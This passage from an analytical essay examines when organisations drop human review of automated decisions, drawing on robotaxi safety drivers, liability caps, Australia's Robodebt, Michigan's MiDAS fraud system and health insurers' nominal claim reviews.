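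Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Teoh and colleagues report that its cars drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024.

Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had to stop running driverless cars in California after a crash in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would probably have got out to look. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi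 business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

Other companies have since taken their drivers out. Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with a monitor in the passenger seat, according to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that cars would start running without monitors. Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to do so only in August. On November 24 the software company Nuro, the carmaker Lucid and Uber announced tests with an empty driver's seat in the San Francisco Bay Area. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) says that employees will ride first and the public in early 2027. In January the partners had hoped to carry customers before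 the end of 2026.

Some new cars have no place for a driver. In July the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) let Amazon's Zoox charge for rides in cars without steering wheels, if state and local authorities agree. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). NHTSA had also proposed a rule to allow robotaxis without brake pedals.

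Tesla did not wait for that rule. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) reported that on September 3 the company put dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal, on the city's streets. Tesla self-certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards. NHTSA then sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the car, with answers due by October 30, according to 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (2026).

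Removing the driver is much harder to reverse when the car has no steering wheel. If a car with ordinary controls develops a dangerous fault, the company can put drivers back while engineers fix it. Tesla's Cybercabs have no steering wheel, so Tesla could only take them off the road. Like the hospital that could not rebuild its team of radiologists, Tesla therefore had more reason to gather evidence before it acted.

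### The cost of a safety driver per mile

US roads have recently had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $13 million to $14 million, so deaths cost about 16 cents a mile. If a robotaxi is exactly as safe as the average human driver, a safety driver who prevents every death saves 16 cents a mile but costs $2 a mile. Counting only deaths, even a perfect safety driver is worth the wage only if the car would otherwise kill someone more than once every 7 million miles, compared with about once every 83 million for human drivers.

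Injuries and property damage add substantially to the harm from crashes. NHTSA estimated the total harm from US crashes in 2019, including pain and lost quality of life, at nearly $1.4 trillion. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, so the harm came to 42 cents a mile, or roughly 55 cents in 2026 prices. The table shows how many times as dangerous as the average human driver a robotaxi would have to be before a safety driver costing $2 a mile paid for themselves.

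| Harm counted | Cost per mile at the human crash rate | Safety driver prevents all of it | Safety driver prevents half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | $0.16 | 12 times | 25 times |
| All crash harm | $0.55 | 3.6 times | 7.3 times |

City streets have more crashes per mile than the national average. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where it operates. At that rate, the average injury crash would have to cost about $530,000 to justify paying for a safety driver who prevented every one, and most injuries cost much less than that.

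These calculations apply only to the decision whether to add a safety driver to a car already on the road. By the last figure in the table, a company would be right to drop a safety driver who prevents half the harm, even if the car were seven times as dangerous as a human driver. Most people would say such a car should not carry passengers at all. EASA's equal-safety test for smaller cockpit crews avoids this problem.

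A company can also lose far more from a crash than the official value of a life. General Motors gave up a robotaxi business after spending over $10 billion on it. The business's collapse began with a crash that killed nobody. If robotaxis killed people as often as human drivers do, and each death cost the company about $170 million, a safety driver who prevented every death would be worth $2 a mile to it. A company whose permits and reputation are at risk may therefore keep its safety drivers long after the cost to victims alone stops justifying them.

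### Waymo's crashes

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of average human drivers on the same kinds of street, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. By this comparison, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, regardless of fault. The second figure works out to about three crashes, compared with about 58 for average drivers over the same distance.

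Waymo did this analysis itself, although it used crash reports that federal rules require and that other researchers can download. Teoh and colleagues instead read the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, because robotaxi companies had to report even slight scrapes. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, though over few miles.

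Both comparisons leave out freeways. They also measure the cars against an average that includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a sober professional. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

Neither comparison directly tests how much the safety driver contributed. That would take crash rates for the same cars with and without one, and Waymo publishes its mileage only for cars without one. The crash reports suggest that a safety driver could now prevent few crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's car to be the main cause of only 5 of its 64 driverless crashes, and possibly of 5 more. In 13 of the 15 rear-end crashes between two vehicles, the other vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, which a person at the wheel can seldom prevent.

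Even if safety drivers could have prevented all three of Waymo's serious crashes, employing them for 271.3 million miles would have cost about $180 million per crash prevented. Each car would also have carried one more person who could be hurt in a collision.

### Why deaths are still hard to compare

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to make a statistical claim about deaths. In the places and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers covered 222 billion miles and were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. At that rate, average drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo was in none, but a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would also have had none about a third of the time.

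By the reasoning behind Lonkar's formula, a company needs about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better than human drivers. With one fatal crash it needs about 215 million miles, and with two it needs about 285 million, which is more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. Fatal crashes count no matter who caused them, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo and one person died.

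Waymo has also tried to answer the question by simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it cannot measure new kinds of mistakes that only the software would make.

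### What is known about Tesla

Tesla has published much less. It reported 14 crashes in about its first eight months in Austin, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). In *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, Grzelewski (2026) cites an estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate. That comparison uses Tesla's own figure for human drivers, one minor collision every 229,000 miles, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026).

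The comparison may be too harsh on Tesla. Teoh and colleagues thought that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the robotaxi crashes they examined. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had about three crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported in 800,000 miles, or 3.8 per million, close to the human rate of 3.5 in Austin. Tesla's true rate is probably higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most minor incidents in June 2025, just before Tesla's service opened. No one outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented.

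In July 2026 a Tesla executive told investors that cars without human monitors had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By Waymo's estimate, human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so an average driver there would have about a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash. Tesla's filings for mid-June to mid-July list two incidents with these cars (EVwire, *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, 2026). In both, another driver hit a stationary Tesla and nobody was hurt.

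*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla announced one million miles without monitors on September 3. According to 苏, the total had reached nearly 2 million by the end of that month. Average drivers in Austin would have had about six injury crashes over that distance, so Tesla's record can begin to show whether its cars injure people less often. It can show almost nothing about deaths, because average drivers would have had only a 4% chance of being in a fatal crash.

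Tesla also cites the billions of miles its customers have driven with its Full Self-Driving software. Those customers had to supervise the car, so their record doesn't show what the software would do alone. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA alleging "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data.

### Permits in California and Texas

California's motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and operating for the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. Texas long required no special permit for driverless cars and barred its cities from adding their own rules. A law passed in 2025 now requires state authorisation, but companies get it largely by declaring that their cars meet the conditions.

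EVwire reported that in July 2026 Tesla was expanding its service without monitors in Texas and Florida but still had a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area. A crash is as deadly in San Francisco as in Austin, and a driver's wage is at least as high, so the permit is the likeliest reason Tesla kept the driver in California.

Nuro, Lucid and Uber did the reverse. They removed the safety driver in the Bay Area while keeping operators at the wheel in Houston, where Texas law would have made removal easier. Strict permits therefore do not always delay removal, if a company is willing to apply for them. They also let the state quickly require drivers again, as happened with Cruise.

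### Did high stakes delay removal or fail to prevent it?

Waymo fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of self-driving cars well. It took 11 years to open a driverless service to the public and expanded it slowly at first, reaching its first million driverless miles more than two years after opening. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough for a police report in those miles. Its crash rate has stayed well below human drivers' as the service has grown.

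Before it removed its safety drivers, Waymo could not have shown that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers. That would have taken at least 136 million miles, and miles with a safety driver are poor evidence because the driver may have prevented fatal crashes. Any robotaxi company can show in advance that minor crashes are rare and use simulation to study worse ones, but it can measure the death rate of driverless cars only by running them.

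Tesla fits the other reading better. It began removing monitors in January 2026, when its cars had a mediocre record at best. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) notes that the removal coincided with reports of five more crashes. Even so, Tesla moved far more slowly than it had promised. Musk had said the service would reach half of the US population by the end of 2025. By late July 2026 it covered a handful of cities, and only 380,000 of its 2.5 million paid miles had been driven without a monitor, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Tesla may have moved slowly because it feared a crash like Cruise's, or because its software was not ready.

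High stakes therefore affected when and how gradually companies removed the driver, but did not stop them from doing so. The basic rule predicts this, since a more reliable machine raises the review threshold. The rule also suggests that the wage mattered. If safety drivers had cost nothing, companies would probably have kept them longer, because even an inattentive one would have prevented some crashes in the early years. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so putting a safety driver in every car would cost it about $8 million a week. Those drivers would prevent, at the very most, three injury crashes a week. People outside the company would bear much of the harm from any error that a safety driver might have caught.

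## When the party that decides does not bear the loss

The basic rule includes the whole loss from an error, L, whoever suffers it. An organisation deciding whether to pay for review usually counts only the part it expects to pay. Economists call a loss externalized if it falls on someone other than the decision-maker. A loss can also be capped, so that the decision-maker pays only up to a limit set by law, a contract or its own assets. General Motors had billions invested in Cruise when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. A start-up with few assets would have had much less to lose from the same crash.

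### A firm that cannot pay for the harm it does

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed people and firms who could cause more harm than they can pay for. Lawyers call them judgment proof, because a court can order them to pay damages but nobody can collect the full amount. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $30,000 treats an accident with $100,000 of liability the same as one with $30,000, because either would take everything they own.

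A firm with assets of A therefore weighs the smaller of L and A, written min(L, A). Review is worth its cost to the firm when

p × d × min(L, A) > c.

Suppose a firm that owns $500,000 uses the better machine from the earlier examples, which errs in 0.01% of cases. An error would do $50 million of damage, and a $50 review catches half of the errors. A review prevents an average loss of $2,500, which is 50 times what it costs. But the firm can lose only the $500,000 it owns, so the review saves it an average of only $25, and the firm skips it.

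| Firm's assets | Average saving to the firm | Average saving to everyone | Does the $50 review pay for the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $25 | $2,500 | No |
| $1 million | $50 | $2,500 | Breaks even |
| $2 million | $100 | $2,500 | Yes |
| $50 million or more | $2,500 | $2,500 | Yes |

The firm with $500,000 would make the same choice if an error could do $50 billion of damage. Once the possible damage exceeds what a firm owns, raising it further gives the firm no more reason to be careful. This seriously weakens the view that large potential losses keep people reviewing consequential decisions.

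Such a firm may also take on work that nobody should do. Suppose each decision earns it $1,000. Even with review, missed errors cause an average of $2,500 in damage per decision, so the work does more harm than good. Without review, the firm expects to lose only $50 per decision (0.01% of $500,000), so it takes the work. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

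Shavell proves that a negligence rule gives firms with few assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, because a firm that takes enough care owes nothing. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes. If courts accepted a review as enough care, a firm that reviewed would owe nothing even for the errors its reviewer missed. Each review would then save the firm p × A instead of p × d × A, and the assets at which a review saves more than it costs would fall from $1 million to $500,000. However, courts would have to determine whether the reviewer had examined the decision or only signed it.

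### What compulsory insurance can do

A firm that cannot pay for a disaster could insure against it, but it has little reason to. If Shavell's person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium pays for losses the victims would otherwise have borne. Governments therefore require some people to buy insurance, including most American drivers.

The effect of compulsory insurance on review depends on whether the insurer can check that the firm reviews. In the example, a fair premium for full cover is $5,000 per decision without review and $2,500 with it. If the insurer can check, it will charge the lower premium only when the firm reviews, and the firm will spend $50 on review to save $2,500. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, so the firm skips the review. Even the firm with $2 million, which would have reviewed without insurance, stops reviewing because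 an error no longer costs it anything.

The government could instead let only firms with enough assets do dangerous work. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that this can shut out some firms that ought to be allowed in. A chemical plant might have a very small chance of causing a loss of several million dollars, making the average loss $100,000. A company able to pay the $100,000 but not the millions would have to close, even if its products were worth far more than the risk. Shavell's 1986 paper also considers making parent companies liable, prosecuting careless managers and requiring the precaution by law. The regulator's knowledge of which precautions to require limits how well the last option works.

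### Debt notices without staff checks in Australia

A public agency may expect never to pay damages for its errors, even though governments seldom lack the money to pay them. Some of those errors also bring in money.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits. In the 2015 budget, the government expected it to save more than A$1 billion. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year between people's reported income and their tax records, often by asking employers for payslips. At its peak, the new system sent about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves.

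Beach (2026) explains the scheme's central calculation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*, the Federal Court's latest judgment on it. The system spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, their income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. An honest claimant therefore seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the person did not explain the mismatch, the system set a debt, and the government could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

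In this way the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some fell deep into debt, went without food or took their own lives, as The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) recounts.

*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. A tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaged income, and the government had legal advice that such debts were unlawful. The scheme continued for almost three more years, until Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court and the government conceded.

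On the department's books, a wrongful demand looked like a success. Suppose it wrongly demanded A$4,000 from each of five people. Four paid, and the fifth won an appeal that cost the department A$500 to handle. The department would have been A$15,500 better off, or A$3,100 per error. A reviewer who caught these errors would have lost the department that income, even before it paid the reviewer's salary. A health insurer has a similar conflict of interest when it wrongly refuses to pay for treatment.

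In 2023 a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, described the "unreality" of the savings officials had projected. The scheme saved about A$400 million but cost nearly A$1 billion to run and unwind. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote that public servants had gone to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings" (preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The inquiry also found that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

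The government eventually paid, agreeing in 2020 to a settlement that SBS puts at A$1.8 billion, most of it for cancelling or refunding the unlawful debts. Compensation made up about A$112 million of the settlement, and about 45% of recipients got less than A$100, according to SBS News. Lawyers reopened the case after the inquiry found new evidence. On June 23, 2026, Beach approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, and The New Daily put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

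Most of that total is money the government had no right to. Compensation for the harm is A$587 million, a third of what the government wrongly demanded. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says claimants who accept a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. By then the ministers who started the scheme will have been out of office for six years, and taxpayers will have covered the cost.

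### Fraud findings by computer in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made similar mistakes on a smaller scale, and it later audited them. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, traces the agency's automated system to the 2008 recession. By 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and state auditors found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. It bought software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to check claims and detect fraud. Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that one goal was to cut more than 400 workers, about a third of the staff.

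From October 2013, MiDAS could accuse people of fraud and fine them without anyone at the agency looking at the case. They had to repay the disputed benefits and pay a fine of four times that amount. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* describes a disabled veteran who had collected $8,946 in benefits and received a bill for more than $50,000. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some notices went to addresses that were years out of date, and anyone who did not appeal within 30 days lost the right to do so.

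By August 2017 Michigan's unemployment agency had reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those. An investigator had taken part in the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44% of those. The gap does not measure exactly how much the investigators helped, because the computer may have sent them a different kind of case.

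Carr and Kohl both give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from the state's first, partial review, which cleared people in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reported. Across the full review, the rate works out to about 70%. Most of the people the agency cleared had been overpaid through a mistake rather than fraud, so they owed a repayment but not a fine of four times the amount. In other cases, MiDAS had counted wages from employers' quarterly reports against benefit weeks in which people had not earned those wages, much the same error as Robodebt's averaging.

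At an error rate of 85%, human review would have cost very little compared with the losses it prevented. Suppose an investigator costs $120 a case and catches half of the wrong findings. Review would then prevent more loss than it costs whenever the amount at stake is above about $280. Grant Bauserman, the named plaintiff in the main lawsuit, received a demand for $19,910. Reviewing cases like his would have prevented nearly $8,500 in losses per case on average.

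But the state gained from these losses to claimants. Charette reports that penalties and interest raised the agency's fund from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. By late 2016 the fund held $155 million, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget, according to a Guardian story in the AI Incident Database.

Bauserman's case took ten months to correct. He protested online soon after the demand arrived in December 2014, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had done nothing wrong and declared its findings void. By that month it had also stopped using computers alone to accuse people of fraud, under pressure from the federal government and a new lawsuit. It returned Bauserman's money and later began refunding $20.8 million to others. The refunds left out late-payment fees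 and court charges that families had run up, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). Carr describes other effects that money could not easily undo, including foreclosures, bankruptcies and people who still fail credit checks.

It was unclear for years whether the state would have to pay for any of this, because the Michigan Supreme Court had never squarely held that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. It did so in July 2022, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. A $20 million settlement followed that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS started.

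Few of the victims shared in the settlement. In 2019 the court had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that MiDAS affected about 40,000 people, of whom 8,205 were eligible and 3,206 filed claims. A filing deadline, like a defendant's inability to pay, can limit how much of the loss the deciding party bears.

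The settlement was small compared with the savings Michigan had hoped for. If each worker cost $60,000 a year, an illustrative figure, employing 400 fewer would save $24 million a year. The state refunded the money it had wrongly taken and also paid compensation equal to about ten months of those savings.

### Caps that lawmakers and companies set on purpose

In the 1950s, private companies were unwilling to build nuclear power plants if one accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay for an accident. Each large US plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds this, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide how to help the remaining victims. In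 exchange, victims of a major release do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Congress renewed the Act in 2024 for another 40 years.

A severe accident could exceed the cap several times over. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has passed 10 trillion yen, well over $60 billion. Japanese law set no limit on what the plant's owner, Tepco, had to pay, but Tepco could not find that much money and the government had to finance it. Even without a legal cap, what a firm can pay is limited by its own assets, as Shavell described.

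US nuclear plants have nevertheless kept licensed operators in their control rooms because federal safety rules require them. Owners also have financial reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a plant worth billions, and every owner helps pay for the others' accidents, so each has an interest in how the others run their plants.

AI companies, like most software companies, cap their liability by contract. The terms of use that OpenAI published in December 2024 limited what it owed a user to the greater of $100 or the past 12 months' fees. Its standard business terms also set the limit at a year's fees. A clinic that pays a vendor $60,000 a year on such terms can recover at most $60,000. Under that cap, in the example with $50 million at stake, having a person check a decision would save the vendor an average of $3.

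Such a contract moves the loss to the customer. This can work well if the customer is a large hospital, because the hospital decides whether a doctor checks the output and can pay if something goes wrong. But a small clinic with $500,000 in assets has too little to lose to justify a $50 review, and so does the vendor. An injured patient, who never signed the contract, can still sue the vendor, but must show that the vendor was careless or that its product was defective.

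### Liability law and insurance for AI

The European Union is about to make the second of these claims easier. Its member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it now expressly covers software, including AI. A court can presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely and the product's complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. Companies cannot use a contract to escape this liability. The directive also ends countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for a series of identical defects, a cap that could not be lower than €70 million.

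The new rules cover death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. A patient injured by an AI system may have a claim, but someone like Bauserman, who was wrongly billed, would not. The directive also addresses product defects, whereas in Michigan and Australia much of the fault lay with the agencies that chose to act on the output without checking it.

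A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have addressed some of these cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover claims based on fault, including fault in how someone used an AI system. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of careless use must therefore rely on national law, and they usually have to prove that the carelessness caused the output.

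Some insurance firms are moving to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary policies, while others sell cover made for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI, meant for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began offering similar policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own safety standard.

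By Shavell's reasoning, the audit matters more than the size of the policy. An insurer that knows whether a person checks the AI's decisions can charge less when someone does. An exclusion makes the firm with $2 million bear its own losses again, so it goes back to reviewing. The firm with $500,000 still does not review, and its victims now have no insurer to claim from.

### Whether the cost comes back to the decider

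High stakes can still protect human review when a firm has more to lose than its assets. After a disaster, its customers may leave, a regulator may close it and its insurer may refuse to renew its policy. If the firm with $500,000 also expects $1 million in future profits, and a disaster would end them, each review saves it $75, which is more than the $50 it costs. A promising start-up may therefore be more careful than its assets alone would justify. A firm that is already failing, or whose owners can close it and open another, lacks this reason to be careful.

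Pressure from reputation also depends on customers being able to go elsewhere. People who avoid a robotaxi after a crash can take a bus, but an unemployed person in Michigan could not apply to a different state agency. The customers also may not be the people harmed. A landlord pays for tenant-screening software, but the applicant bears the loss from a wrongful rejection.

Even when the party that decides later has to pay for the loss, the delay and the chance of avoiding payment reduce the cost it expects. About 8% of the people affected by MiDAS claimed a share of the settlement, and they waited about ten years. An agency that foresaw this and discounted future costs at 7% a year would have counted each dollar of compensation it ought to pay as about 4 cents. The official who made the choice might have counted nothing, expecting to be in another job by then.

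Catalini and colleagues expect firms to leave work unchecked when other people bear the losses from failures. Both benefit scandals fit that prediction, although neither agency had competitors and neither system was advanced AI. The scandals came to light because they went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often agencies behave this way. In both countries, courts, journalists and the victims' lawyers eventually forced a change, but they could not prevent the harm, which matters most when the harm is irreversible. Beach's judgment sets aside part of the new settlement for people who became mentally ill after the death of someone the government had pursued for a Robodebt.

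Regulators can act sooner because they can require human review before anyone suffers a loss. According to Kohl, guidance from the US Department of Labor now bars states from letting automated systems decide unemployment claims without it. Such a rule applies regardless of what an agency stands to lose, but its effect depends on what the reviewer does. Michigan's investigators took part in more than 22,000 fraud findings, and nearly half of those were also wrong.

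## Human sign-off without time to review

Laws that require a person to approve each decision rarely set how long the person must spend on it. An organisation under cost pressure can therefore keep the approver without allowing time for review. This is nominal review, meaning sign-off by someone who lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. Such a reviewer catches almost no errors, so d is close to zero, and under the basic rule the sign-off is worth almost nothing. An organisation may still pay for it because the signature satisfies a law or a contract.

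### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx to check bills for certain tests after patients have had them. Software compares the test with the diagnosis on the bill. Cigna pays if the pair is on its list, and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims. In 2023 ProPublica reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

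Cigna's doctors denied about 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. At ten minutes each, the denials would have taken 50,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 330 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed roughly 150 full-time doctors instead of a third of one doctor's time. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which at ten minutes each would have taken about ten years of full-time work.

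Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. When the review is done properly, with a nurse screening the claim and a doctor reading it, a denial can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the tests themselves. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said the company had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. The cost of review had therefore protected patients with small claims from denials, even though nobody read their files.

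PxDx removed that protection. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would then deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have wiped out that saving, but a PxDx review cost almost nothing, so the change would still save money. Cigna added the test.

Cigna (2023) replied publicly that the check happens after treatment, so no patient goes without a test because of it. The company says it applies PxDx to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. According to Cigna, most patients with in-network doctors owe nothing extra after a denial, and a doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the bill. It also says that the savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the care, and that the software is simple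 code-matching rather than AI. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they approve a denial. The Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* adds that a doctor receives no more than 50 claims at a time, which fits the former doctor's account of submitting 50 at once.

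Cigna's defense is strongest on the stakes, because a $350 bill is a modest loss that Cigna can refund, and a careful review could easily cost more than the errors it prevents. The defense is weaker on whether a doctor decides anything. The doctor can add something only when Cigna's list is wrong about a patient, and would usually have to open the patient's file to find that out. Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain, had a blood test that showed he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

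Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could make the decision as long as a medical director "pushes the button". He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but let the patients argue that Cigna had breached its duty to them and broken California law. At that stage he had to assume their allegations were true, so he has not found that Cigna's doctors skipped their reviews.

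Two of the six original plaintiffs remain. Drozd ruled that three could not challenge PxDx because it had not handled their claims, and a fourth dropped out in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed October 29 as the date for the remaining plaintiffs to ask to represent everyone affected. Trial is set for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

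### Staff targets and a forecast

A reviewer needs more than time. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, owns naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans. These are private plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. An algorithm called nH Predict compares each patient with a database of 6 million others and forecasts how long the patient will need nursing home care. A case manager gathers the medical records and recommends either more care or an end to payment. A naviHealth doctor then makes the final decision.

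Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT obtained internal naviHealth documents. Their articles, collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, report that the company told case managers in 2022 to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and cut this to less than 1% in 2023. Under the 2023 target, ten patients with forecasts totalling 100 days could stay less than one extra day in total.

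Such a target leaves almost no room for a patient whom the algorithm has misjudged. With 15-day forecasts, a 1% allowance is 0.15 days per patient, so one patient who stays 60 extra days would use up the allowance for 400, unless others leave early. When Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, the algorithm forecast a 15-day stay, but she stayed nearly three months. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, stopped paying for her care within days of the forecast date, when she still could not put weight on the leg. The bill reached almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that the insurer should have paid.

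Case managers were also short of time. One told Ross and Herman that a usual list of 27 patients had grown to 40 in one week, and that nobody could process so many properly. Another, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing her targets, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late.

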